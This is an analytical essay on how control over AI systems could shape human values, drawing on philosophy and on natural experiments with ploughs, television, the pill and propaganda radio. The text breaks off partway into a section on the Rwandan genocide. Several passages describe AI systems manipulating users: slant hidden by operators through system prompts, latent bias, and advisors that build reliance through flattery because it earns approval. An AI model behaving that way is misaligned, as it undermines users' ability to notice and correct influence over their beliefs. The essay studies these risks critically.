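# How control over AI becomes influence over human values, and which value conflicts it may intensify

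## What is meant by values, control and influence

People who build, own or regulate an AI system decide much of what it says, recommends and refuses to do. By late 2025, almost a billion people used general-purpose AI, which can write, answer questions and do many other tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Control over such systems may also give a few people influence over what everyone else values, a worry that is older than AI.

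In *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943, the writer C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is power that some people hold over others, with nature as the tool. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone with money can use them, but their makers and owners can withhold them, and a person who owns a wireless set is a target for other people's propaganda. In the extreme case Lewis described, a generation that mastered psychology and education could determine the values of everyone born after it, and a small group within that generation, "the conditioners", would choose those values.

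Lewis believed in an objective right and wrong, and he thought that anyone who shaped other people's values without accepting it was a tyrant. He also made a factual claim, that somebody will one day be able to shape people's values, but he offered little evidence for it. He remarked that educational planners since Plato had achieved very little of what they attempted, and he credited stubborn mothers, nurses and children for this. But he expected techniques to improve until nobody could resist them.

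In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, named AI companies themselves as a risk because they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

The controller of an AI system is whoever can decide how it behaves. Suppose the controller makes the system lean one way when it could have leaned another. That choice influences people's values to the extent that those values later differ from what they would have been otherwise. Influence in this sense doesn't require bad intention. It also comes in degrees, so Lewis's picture of people remade at will could be wrong while a modest version of it is right.

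### Values, attitudes and behaviour

A value is a lasting view of what is good, important or right, and it guides many separate opinions and choices. An attitude is a view for or against one particular thing, such as a policy. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) makes much the same distinction in *Understanding values*. He adds that people rank their values by importance, and that almost any choice bears on several values at once, so the trade-off between them guides what a person thinks and does.

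A woman might support security cameras in her street because she ranks safety above privacy. If she reads good evidence that cameras do not deter burglars and turns against them, her attitude has changed but her values have not, and she would still support cameras that worked. If she instead came to rank privacy above safety, she would oppose even working cameras, and probably phone tracking and identity checks as well. In either case her behaviour may stay the same, and she may go on voting for the councillor who put the cameras up.

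Two neighbours may disagree about security cameras. If they differ over whether cameras stop burglars, evidence could settle the matter. If they agree on everything the cameras do, but one puts safety first and the other privacy, they have a value conflict. Schwartz regards some value conflicts as nearly universal, such as those between openness to change and the wish for order and tradition, or between getting ahead and caring for others.

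If values form a ranking, a person's values can change when an old value moves up or down, even if the person acquires no new ones. Lewis would have agreed on this point, since he thought that nobody could invent a new value any more than a new primary colour, and that modern ideologies take one piece of traditional morality and inflate its importance. A controller who wanted to change people's values would therefore most plausibly try to change how people rank the values they already have.

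Changes in values are hard to measure. Survey researchers think of values as deep and abstract, but according to the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), they usually measure them with sets of attitude questions. Most experiments on AI and opinion also measure attitudes. If answers to one policy question change, people may have changed only their attitude or also the value behind it. The evidence for a change in values is stronger if several attitudes change together, including some that the message did not address, and the changes last for months.

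### Who controls an AI system

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first gather and filter an enormous collection of text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict that text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside its network. Post-training follows and takes more human labour. Developers push the model towards the conduct they want by showing it examples of good answers, or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer and penalising the rest.

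The finished model then becomes part of a product, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and filters that block some inputs or outputs. Whoever operates the product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Developers keep updating the system after release, so its leanings can shift while people are using it.

People can exert control at any of these points. Owners hire the people in charge and set their goals, often without touching the system. Developers set the weights through training. Operators choose the system prompt, the filters and the customers. Governments can forbid or require certain outputs by law, which binds all the others. On social media, control over the feed algorithm, the program that selects and orders the posts each user sees, is divided in a similar way.

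Different parties often hold these powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall the weights afterwards, and whoever downloads them can remove safeguards more easily and give the model new instructions. By contrast, outsiders know little about how developers train and test most of the advanced models, which makes it hard for users to allow for any slant in the answers.

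A controller does not always control everything. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that designers who effectively control a system hold the power it exerts. If the system's behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale that nobody can effectively supervise, then perhaps the system itself exercises the power. Lewis did not consider that people's values could drift under the influence of machines with no conditioner directing them.

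### Three kinds of power

The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first and most visible is getting one's way in an open conflict. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied this in New Haven by checking whose preferences prevailed in disputed decisions. The second, which is less visible, is deciding which questions come up at all, so that some grievances never get a hearing. The third, which Lukes considers the deepest, is shaping what other people want so that they never come into conflict with the powerful.

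AI can serve each of these. An employer can use software to monitor staff and make them follow its rules. An image generator that refuses to draw a celebrity's face takes an option away from its users, which Lazar counts as a way of governing them. The selection of facts in a chatbot's answers can change what people believe and desire. Only this last kind of power acts directly on values, but the others can affect them indirectly, because people tend to adjust their desires to what they think is feasible (social scientists call these adaptive preferences). A user who never hears of an option may stop wanting anything like it.

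A well-known difficulty with Lukes's third dimension is that contented people look the same whether they formed their views themselves or someone else shaped them. People may also only pretend to agree. The anthropologist James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and prison camps, argued that dominated people act out consent in public and voice their dissent among themselves. Users of a slanted AI system might likewise repeat its views without believing them. Agreement with the system's owner is therefore not enough to show that the system influenced people's values. One also has to know what they, or people like them, would have thought without it.

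### When a change of values is legitimate

Parents, teachers and friends change people's values all the time, and usually nobody objects. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor hinder legitimate change. She judges legitimacy by how the change happens, whatever the result. In *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she calls a change illegitimate when something seriously impedes the person's ability to determine it and correct its course. Two people may both come to love jazz, one by going to concerts out of curiosity and the other in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Only the concert-goer could have stopped at any point.

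Philosophers who write about manipulation describe something similar. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) presents an objection to this definition. Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure happen openly, and most people would still call them manipulative.

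Suppose a chatbot persuades a user, with accurate facts and sound reasoning, to care more about the suffering of animals. This is acceptable on both accounts, since the user can see the argument, check it and reject it. In a 2024 essay on Lewis, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even this case poses a problem if there is no objective morality, because it is then hard to explain how arguing someone into a new basic value differs from conditioning them. It would be safest to help people see what follows from values they already hold, but small children have no settled values, and adults' values are still partly unformed. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is far too broad, because every parent without the right theory of ethics would count as a tyrant. He also distinguishes altering an existing person's mind against their wishes from creating someone who has certain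 values from the start. Ammann's test largely avoids the problem, since it depends on whether the user could have turned back, not on whether the new value is correct.

If the operator instructs the same chatbot, in its system prompt, to give the best arguments for one side and weak ones for the other, the influence is hidden, even if every sentence is true. Users cannot correct for a slant they cannot see. An operator might argue that some slant is unavoidable because any reply has to mention something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with a good analogy. Passengers on a packed subway train inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately shoves his rival for a job out of the door.

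The harder case is a latent bias, a leaning in the model's ordinary answers that nobody asked for. Several definitions of manipulation require intent, so they would exclude it. On Ammann's account it is still a problem, because the user is no better able to notice it than a deliberate bias. A reader's comment below her essay on the risks supports this. The reader writes that most recommender systems maximise the next click and change people by accident, whereas a system that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to change them. Even a wholly benevolent firm could build the second kind, because nobody yet knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

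A flattering companion is different again. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, many of whom presumably know they are being charmed and like it. Charm is on the Encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics, yet there is nothing hidden about it. What Ammann's test asks is whether the user could still walk away, and here Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a simple model. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. After each round it becomes

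ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly a message builds reliance (flattery has a high η) and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η at 0.2 and δ at 0.1, to take invented numbers, a person who starts out independent follows the advice 44% of the time after three rounds, and the share levels off at two thirds.

An advisor that earns approval in each round benefits from building reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so checking individual messages for slant would miss it. But Oberman's model keeps the person's goals fixed and leaves changes in what people want for later work. The advisor therefore gains power over what the person does, and may never affect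 their values.

### From control to influence over a society

For control over an AI system to become influence over a society's values, all of the following must hold.

1. The controller can set the system's behaviour, and it leans the way the controller chose.
2. People are exposed to that behaviour, in sufficient numbers and on matters that bear on their values.
3. Exposure changes them, in their values and not merely in what they say to a researcher.
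4. The change lasts after the conversation or the scrolling ends.
5. The changes do not cancel out across people, or against the pull of families, schools and rival systems.

If any one of these fails completely, strength in the others cannot make up for it. For example, a propaganda model that follows its instructions perfectly has no influence if nobody reads its output. But where all five hold, even small effects can matter. Lazar notes that in an evenly divided electorate, moving each voter by a fraction of a per cent could have a large combined effect.

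Researchers can use a randomised experiment to test whether exposure changes people. They assign participants at random, say to a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, and afterwards ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbots. If 54% of one group and 50% of the other then support a policy, the persuasion effect is four percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size with 1,000 people in each group, but would very rarely do so with 5,000 in each. The four points are also an average, so they could mean that four people in a hundred moved one way, or that ten did and six moved the other way.

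Lukes's third dimension requires this comparison, but most experiments run for minutes or weeks with volunteers, so they reveal little about lasting change or a whole society. To study those, researchers often depend on natural experiments, in which an accident of history or geography, rather than a random draw, divides people into groups, for instance when a television signal reached one valley but a mountain blocked it from the next.

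Lewis assumed that most of the five conditions held. His conditioners had an irresistible technique and no competitors, since he imagined one dominant age and one small minority ruling within it. Today several companies and governments control AI systems and want different things from them. Even a technique that worked on individuals might therefore leave a society's values roughly unchanged, or pull groups of people in opposite directions.

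## How earlier technologies changed what people value

People have used ploughs for thousands of years, and television and the contraceptive pill for more than two generations, so these technologies offer better evidence about lasting change than short experiments with AI can. Philosophers call it techno-moral change when a technology alters what people believe to be good or right, or how they act on those beliefs. The term applies whether or not the new beliefs are better.

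### Six mechanisms

Philosophers of technology distinguish six ways in which technology changes what people value. The simplest is that it adds options. Before hospitals had mechanical ventilators, a patient whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and there was nothing to decide. Ventilators let doctors keep the body going, which also preserved organs that other patients needed. Doctors and families then had to decide whether it was right to keep someone on a machine for the sake of a transplant. Most ethicists came to accept it, preferably with the patient's prior consent. New options can also remove old excuses. Nobody expected people to answer a landline while out for a walk, but someone who ignores a mobile phone may have to explain why.

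A technology can also change how risky a choice is. By some estimates, effective contraception cut a couple's yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. Sex before marriage became much less dangerous, and in many countries it later lost most of its stigma. Other technologies make choices riskier. A girl in a strict religious community who breaks its rules among friends now risks being filmed, because any of them may have a camera.

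Some technologies enable new relationships. A gay teenager in a conservative village can find people like himself online, or move to a city where many of them live. As people deal with more distant strangers, they have to work out what they owe them, and some philosophers count growing concern for strangers as a mark of moral progress. People can also form relationships with companion robots and chatbots, though philosophers disagree about whether these can be worth as much as friendship.

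Technology can shift burdens and expectations within existing relationships. The economist Jeremy Greenwood argues that washing machines and other appliances freed enough of women's time for them to take jobs, and that people then began to expect women to work. Sceptics reply that households instead started washing clothes more often, and that women still did the washing. Expectations changed in both accounts. Email similarly led office workers to feel that they should answer messages in the evening, and some countries have passed laws to stop employers from demanding this.

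Technology can also change the balance of power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers before and after customers began to buy by phone and over the internet. In the showroom, customers knew little about prices and found it hard to leave, and salespeople often lied to hurry them. Once customers could compare dealers and hang up, the salespeople bargained more honestly. This does not show that they cared more about honesty, because lying no longer helped them make sales.

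Finally, a technology can change how people perceive a situation. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that ultrasound presents the foetus to its parents as a separate being and a possible patient, and makes them choose whether to have the child. The images probably strengthened the convictions of people who already believed that a foetus deserves protection. Other people could see a defect in the same images and take it as a reason to end the pregnancy. Ultrasound may therefore deepen a value conflict.

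### Concepts and new values

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster and a colleague have replied that moral concepts mediate these changes. Ventilators raised the question of whether a patient with a beating heart and a dead brain was alive. Doctors and lawyers settled it with the concept of brain death, after which removing the patient's organs no longer counted as killing. Similarly, the idea of reproductive autonomy let women claim as a right the control over pregnancy that the pill had made possible. If concepts matter this much, countries with the same technology may develop different moral views. Japan had ventilators too, but its law did not recognise brain death until 1997, and then only for people who had agreed to donate their organs.

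The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina explain how new values arise. Following the pragmatist John Dewey, they treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience. When a technology creates a situation that existing values don't clearly settle, people inquire into what troubles them and reach a judgement about that case. They may find that an existing value applies, adapt one, or articulate a new one, which becomes widely shared if it proves useful in other cases. Environmental sustainability is a plausible example of a new value, since few people named it as one before the pollution of the twentieth century. Lewis would presumably have considered it the old duty to posterity, not a new value.

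### What makes an action appealing

These accounts describe how values could change, but they give no way of telling a change in values from a change in circumstances. The economists La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, offer a simple framework that helps. The appeal of an action *a* to a person is

u(a) = f(v, y, p)

where v is the intrinsic valuation, meaning how much the person values the action whatever other people do. The material payoff, such as a wage or a fine, is y, and p is the share of the population who choose the same action. The appeal rises with v and y, and it also rises with p if people like to conform.

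Suppose no wives work outside the home in a village of 100 households, all of which object to it. It would take 1 euro a week to outweigh the first household's objection, 2 euros for the second, and so on up to 100. A new factory then offers jobs worth 20 euros a week. If nobody cares what the neighbours do, 20 wives take jobs. If each working wife makes the idea half a euro more acceptable to every household, the number rises to 40, even though no household has changed its own view of whether wives should work.

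Survey answers can mislead in a similar way. In much of the world, a larger share of people call leisure very important than did twenty years ago. But La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott point out that people want more free time when they earn enough to afford it, so higher incomes alone could explain the increase.

The three components also affect one another. In an experiment in Afghanistan, a higher payoff reduced an action's intrinsic appeal. Most people regarded reporting a colleague's wrongdoing as a moral duty, but when the report earned a reward, almost 70% found it morally repugnant, and teachers reported absent colleagues less often.

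The six mechanisms act mainly on these components:

| Mechanism | Where it acts first |
|---|---|
| Adding options | On none of the three: people must work out how to value a new action |
| Changing the cost of decisions | Material payoff |
| Enabling new relationships | Social interaction, because people compare themselves with different people |
| Changing burdens and expectations | Social interaction |
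| Changing the balance of power | Material payoff, through what one party can give or withhold |
| Changing perception | Intrinsic valuation |

Only a change in perception acts directly on what people value. The other mechanisms usually change behaviour first. Values may then change too, for instance if parents raise their children to see the new behaviour as normal, or values may stay the same.

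### The plough

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough made societies less equal for women. Farming with hoes and digging sticks does not take great strength, and women can do it with small children nearby. Ploughing takes strong arms and a firm grip, and the animals that pull the plough are dangerous to children. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women usually did. Men therefore took over the fields and women worked in the home. According to Boserup's hypothesis, people came to believe that women belonged there, and kept believing it after they had left farming.

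In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this with records of 1,265 pre-industrial ethnic groups. By matching the groups to languages spoken today, they estimated the share of each country's population that descends from plough users. They compared 165 countries, allowing for income, climate and several features of the ancestral societies. Women's labour force participation was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descends from plough users than in one where nobody does. The average across all the countries was 51%.

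This correlation does not prove that the plough was the cause. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018), which re-examines the study, describes two problems. Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough, which would exaggerate its effect. Richer societies may also have been more likely to adopt the plough and may treat women more equally today, which would hide part of its effect.

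Alesina and colleagues therefore looked for an influence on ploughing that was unrelated to people's views on women, and chose soil and climate. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing because farmers must prepare a lot of land in a short time. Sorghum and millet benefit much less, although they yield about as much food and people eat them in similar ways. If female employment today is lower among people whose ancestors lived on land suited to wheat, the plough is a likely reason. This method gave a larger estimate, about 22 points.

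The method works only if crop type affects women's work solely through the plough. This assumption failed a standard statistical check for women's employment, probably because of land suited to sorghum and millet. Such land hardly predicts whether a group ploughed, yet women whose ancestors lived on it are much more likely to work today, so it must also affect women's work in some other way. The estimate of 22 points is therefore unreliable. The assumption passed the same check for women's ownership of firms and their share of seats in parliament, both of which were also lower in countries with a plough tradition.

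Comparisons within countries gave mixed results. In the World Values Survey, people in districts with a plough heritage were more likely than others in their country to say that men have more right to scarce jobs, and they rated men more highly as political leaders. But women in these districts were just as likely to work as women elsewhere in the country. The survey recorded where people lived, not their ethnic group, which may have blurred the result. In census data from eight countries, which did record ethnicity, women from plough-using groups were on average four percentage points less likely to work. There was no clear difference in Mongolia, where even the groups that ploughed lived mainly from their herds, or in the Philippines, where the reason is unknown.

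The best evidence that values themselves changed comes from immigrants' daughters. Women born in the United States face the same laws and labour markets wherever their parents came from. If both parents came from the same country, a full plough heritage lowered a woman's likelihood of being in the labour force by about 6 percentage points, and by almost 14 if she was married. Her parents had left their country's institutions behind, so they must have passed on something else, probably beliefs about women. However, emigrants are not typical of their countries, and many settle near one another, where they can recreate some of the social pressures they left.

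In *Understanding Cultural Change*, the economist Raquel Fernández (2025) argues that Boserup's explanation accounts for women working at home but not for their lower status. One could as easily imagine a society that looked down on men for toiling in the fields like animals while women ruled the home. She suspects that men's strength also mattered beyond field work, because strong men could protect crops and livestock from thieves or steal other people's.

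Based on the study, the plough probably had a lasting effect on beliefs about women, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

### Soap operas in Brazil

Television can directly affect what people value for its own sake by showing them other ways to live. Between 1965 and 1999, the network Rede Globo almost monopolized Brazilian soap operas, which most of the country watched at eight in the evening. Brazilian families were large, but over 70% of the female characters in Globo's soaps had no children, and around 20% had one.

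Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea asked whether the programmes reduced births. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so they used the 1991 census to compare a woman's likelihood of giving birth in a given year with and without the signal in her area the year before. This helped separate the signal's effect from the many other changes in Brazil during these years, and from differences between viewers and non-viewers in wealth and in whether they lived in town or country. Women had fewer children once the signal arrived, and the effect was as large as that of 1.6 extra years of schooling, according to La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott.

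This design could still mislead if Globo had expanded first into places where birth rates were about to fall anyway. The researchers argued that the timing depended on political favours in awarding licences, which would make it close to accidental. Several details also point to the soaps themselves as the cause. The effect was larger for women close in age to the main characters, and in years when the story was about upward social mobility. Parents also changed the names they gave their children after Globo arrived, which a new road or clinic would be unlikely to cause.

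As Fernández notes, the study could not establish that Brazilians' ideas about the ideal family size had changed. Perhaps women who already wanted fewer children found it easier to say so because they knew everyone around them was watching the same programmes. In that case, p would explain the smaller families better than v.

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster surveyed rural women in five Indian states over three years, as cable television reached some villages but not others. After cable arrived, women were less likely to accept that a husband may beat his wife, and their preference for sons weakened. Some women may only have learned which answers sounded modern, but women also reported more freedom to go out and a greater say in the household.

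### The contraceptive pill

The pill went on sale in the United States as a contraceptive in 1960. Over the next two decades, Americans became more tolerant of sex before marriage and married later, and many more women entered the professions. Women made up about 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. But those years also brought legal abortion, a women's movement and new laws against discrimination, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the pill caused these changes.

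In a 2002 study, the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used differences between state laws to examine how the pill affected women's marriages and careers. In the late 1960s, most states did not let an unmarried woman under 21 obtain the pill without her parents' consent. Around 1970, many of them lowered the age of majority, largely because the Vietnam War had made it awkward to draft men who could not vote. This also let 18-year-olds get the pill without parental consent, earlier in some states than in others. Goldin and Katz compared college-educated women of the same ages across these states. They found that early access to the pill reduced the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points and was linked to professional careers.

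Goldin and Katz described two routes to this result. First, the pill changed the material payoff of studying law, because a woman could spend years on the degree without having to choose between celibacy and the risk of pregnancy. Second, some women's choices changed the options open to others. As more women waited to marry, more men stayed single for longer, so waiting became less risky even for women who never took the pill, since they could still expect to find a good husband at 28.

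States were changing other laws at about the same time, which weakens the design. When the economist Caitlin Myers re-examined the legal record in 2017, she found that access to the pill probably did change sexual behaviour. But she found little sign that it delayed marriage or motherhood, and attributed those delays mainly to legal abortion. The evidence for the pill's part in changing sexual morals is therefore stronger than the evidence for its part in women's careers. Both studies also measured what women did, not what they valued.

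### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology determines how a society develops, including its morality. Karl Marx's famous version is that the hand mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam mill produces one with industrial capitalists. The usual objection is that societies choose how to use their tools.

Saudi Arabia had cars for generations but forbade women to drive them. After the government lifted the ban, researchers randomly allocated scarce places in driving lessons. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report that women in every group who received a place moved around more, but only widows and women who had never married became more likely to work. Employment fell among married women, apparently because their husbands objected, so the lessons' effect on employment depended on who had a say in the household.

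Technological determinism also does a poor job of explaining how American views on homosexuality changed. By 1973, almost every home already had a television, but only around 20% of Americans approved of same-sex relationships, and approval barely moved for two decades. It then rose by over 11 percentage points in 1992 and 1993. Fernández and two colleagues attribute the jump to politics. The AIDS epidemic had led gay Americans to organise, the two main parties took opposite sides on gay people in the military, and the evening news covered gay issues more than ever before. By 2016 approval had reached 59%. Television helped to spread the change, but opponents of the change had been able to use it for just as long.

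Societies with the same technologies also do not always move in the same direction. Mobile phones and the internet spread almost everywhere in the two decades before 2022. In almost all the low-income countries the World Values Survey covered, the share of people who said that men have more right to scarce jobs than women rose. In upper-middle-income countries, it tended to fall.

A determinist can answer that competition keeps societies from choosing freely. A people that refused the plough might have gone hungry, or lost its land to neighbours who grew more food. Alesina and colleagues describe a similar process, suggesting that beliefs spread according to how much they benefit the people who hold them, and that unequal beliefs about women were relatively beneficial in ploughing societies. Such competition makes some tools hard to refuse, but it seems to leave plenty of room in how people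 respond to them. Plough ancestry accounts for about 6% of the differences between countries in women's employment. In the United States, where most people descend from plough users, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. It is more accurate to say that a technology makes some values easier to hold and others harder. Verbeek similarly holds that technology actively shapes morality but does not settle it.

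### Change that nobody directed

A technology can change a society's values without anyone choosing the change. Farmers adopted the plough to grow more grain and could not have foreseen that it would affect beliefs about women, even among their distant descendants working in American offices. Nobody controlled the plough's use, so nobody could adjust every plough at once or withdraw it from people who used it in the wrong way.

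Margaret Sanger and Katharine McCormick had a moral purpose in promoting and funding research on the pill. They wanted women to decide when to have children, and to a large extent they succeeded. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who helped run the early trials, hoped that his Church would accept the pill, but it did not. The economist Marina Adshade argues that contraception also helped make births outside marriage respectable, which none of the pill's sponsors had planned. In her account, as sex before marriage became acceptable, more unmarried couples had it, some of them carelessly, and children born to unmarried parents became too common to be shocking.

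Two of the three studies were possible because of political decisions made for other reasons. American legislators lowered the age of majority with soldiers in mind, and Brazilian politicians handed out broadcasting licences as favours. Both decisions probably changed how people lived, so both count as influence, although neither group was trying to change anyone's family life. They could hardly have steered it reliably, since they did not know what effect they were having.

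Globo had more control over its influence than any maker of ploughs, because it could rewrite its characters every season and reach all its viewers on the same evening. Its effect on births did not depend on whether the network wanted smaller families. If it had wanted larger ones, it could have tried giving its heroines five children each. Governments that broadcast propaganda have exploited this kind of control.

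We can separate a technology's influence from its controller's by imagining the same technology in different hands. If a rival had owned Brazil's only national soap operas and filled them with large, happy families, birth rates might well have fallen more slowly. The plough's effect on values, by contrast, would have been the same whoever owned the ironworks that made it. AI systems are likely to have both kinds of effect. People who can get instant answers from a chatbot may lose patience with slower human experts whichever company runs it, but whether they also come to rank liberty above equality could depend on the company.

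## What owners and governments achieved by controlling broadcast media

Rede Globo had no known plan to make Brazilian families smaller, but other broadcasters wanted votes or obedience, so researchers can compare their aims with the results. Most of these comparisons are natural experiments that rely on hills or distance happening to weaken the signal in some places.

### German radio before and after 1933

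German governments controlled radio almost from its beginnings in 1923, but for several years it carried little politics. Around 1929 the Weimar Republic's ministers introduced political news that favoured the government and gave the Nazis hardly any airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the same transmitters. His party then dominated the radio for the five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete. By then about a quarter of households had a registered set.

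Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used this change in control to separate the influence of radio from that of its controller. They predicted signal strength in each area, used local subscription figures to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners, and compared how the Nazi vote grew in areas with and without access. In an invented example, if the Nazi share rose from 3% to 20% in a town without reception and from 3% to 17% in a similar town with it, radio would have reduced the Nazi share by three percentage points. Comparing growth removes the effect of any fixed difference between the towns, such as one being more Catholic.

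While the Weimar government controlled the news, the Nazis gained support more slowly where people had radio. During the 1933 campaign, radio helped the Nazis instead. As they consolidated the dictatorship, it also helped them enrol new party members.

The reversal is the strongest part of the evidence, because any hidden feature of towns with good reception that explained it would have had to make them resist the Nazis in 1930 and then push them towards the Nazis just as the broadcasts changed. Storm troopers were also terrorising the opposition in early 1933. This could bias the comparison only if the terror was worse where reception was good, which is possible because cities tended to have both transmitters and street violence.

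Neither the Weimar government nor the Nazis got everything they wanted from controlling radio. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18.3% in 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, although state radio was used against them for most of that time. In March 1933, when they controlled the radio and the police, they won 43.9%, still short of a majority. Unemployment and the collapse of the older parties clearly mattered a great deal, while radio somewhat slowed the Nazis' rise and later somewhat sped it up.

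Once in power, the Nazis broadcast anti-Semitic propaganda to the whole country. Adena and her co-authors studied how often ordinary people denounced Jews to the authorities, along with anti-Semitic letters to *Der Stürmer*, a newspaper devoted to hatred of Jews. They also used records of past anti-Semitism in each place, including violence against Jews centuries earlier. Radio increased denunciations and letters where anti-Semitism had been strong, but where it had been weak, people with access to radio committed fewer of these acts than people without it.

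Perhaps the broadcasts disgusted listeners who had no quarrel with their Jewish neighbours. Whatever the reason, the same programme widened the differences between places, which a national average would have hidden. It is less clear that the broadcasts changed anyone's values, since a man who already hated Jews might have learned from the radio only that he could now denounce them safely.

### Fox News and the Republican vote

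Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a conservative cable channel, in October 1996. It had to persuade each local cable company to carry it, often in place of another channel, so neighbouring towns received it in different years. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The towns that received the channel had not been moving towards the Republicans before it existed. Nationally, the effect came to about 200,000 votes in the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida by 537 votes.

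Few people in these towns watched Fox, so its effect on those who did must have been larger than the town-wide average. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox convinced 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who remembered watching in the past week as a viewer. The estimate is 11% to 28% when they count only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary.

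Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox barely covered. This suggests that viewers moved towards the party in general, not just towards Bush. But the channel also raised turnout, especially in Democratic districts, so some of the extra votes probably came from people who were already conservative but would otherwise have stayed at home.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places the original data listed as lacking Fox in 2000 did have it. With better data, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. They also estimated Fox's effect from its channel position, since people watch a channel more when its number is lower. Where Fox's position led people to watch an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican share among them rose by 0.3 points. The same method found no clear effect for MSNBC, a rival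 that moved to the left from about 2006.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which watching slanted news shifts viewers' ideology, and the shift makes them want more of the same news. In this model, removing Fox from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The last figure is large enough to decide most presidential elections. But it depends on the model's assumptions about how ideology develops over years of viewing, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of towns.

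In the model, Fox would have attracted the most viewers by being much closer to the centre than it was. Its managers may have accepted a smaller audience in return for more influence, or they may have misjudged the market. Newspapers seem to work differently. In earlier research on American papers, the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that a paper's slant mostly followed its readers' politics and that its owner's politics explained little of it.

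### Berlusconi's entertainment channels

Silvio Berlusconi launched his first national television network in 1980. In 1984, judges ordered the seizure of his transmitters for broadcasting nationally without permission, but the prime minister, his political ally Bettino Craxi, issued an emergency decree that let him keep broadcasting. Berlusconi and several associates later said, however, that before 1992 he had no intention of entering politics. His channels, which became Mediaset, showed almost nothing but films and light entertainment, and had no news until 1991.

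*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared Italian towns that received Berlusconi's channels before 1985 with similar towns where the terrain delayed reception by a few years. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party, Forza Italia, did about one percentage point better in the towns with early access. The gap lasted for five elections, until 2008, although nearly all Italians had been able to watch the channels since 1990. Among people who were under 10 or over 55 when the channels arrived, the effect was close to 10 points.

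Older and younger viewers seem to have responded for different reasons. Older viewers grew attached to the channels and kept watching when the channels introduced news programmes strongly biased towards Berlusconi. People who had watched as children did worse at reading and arithmetic as adults and took less interest in politics. Forza Italia was popular with such voters, and Berlusconi used simpler language than his rivals.

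Only the older viewers' response depended on Berlusconi's control of the news. The children's response could have helped any politician who spoke simply, and in 2013 it apparently helped the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with quite different policies from Forza Italia's. Forza Italia's advantage in these towns disappeared that year, and the Five Star Movement did better there instead. Durante and colleagues also found that people with early access were more receptive to populist messages but no more attached to traditional right-wing values.

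### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, after the assassination of Rwanda's president, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), the country's most popular station, was founded by Hutu hardliners and called for the Tutsi to be exterminated.

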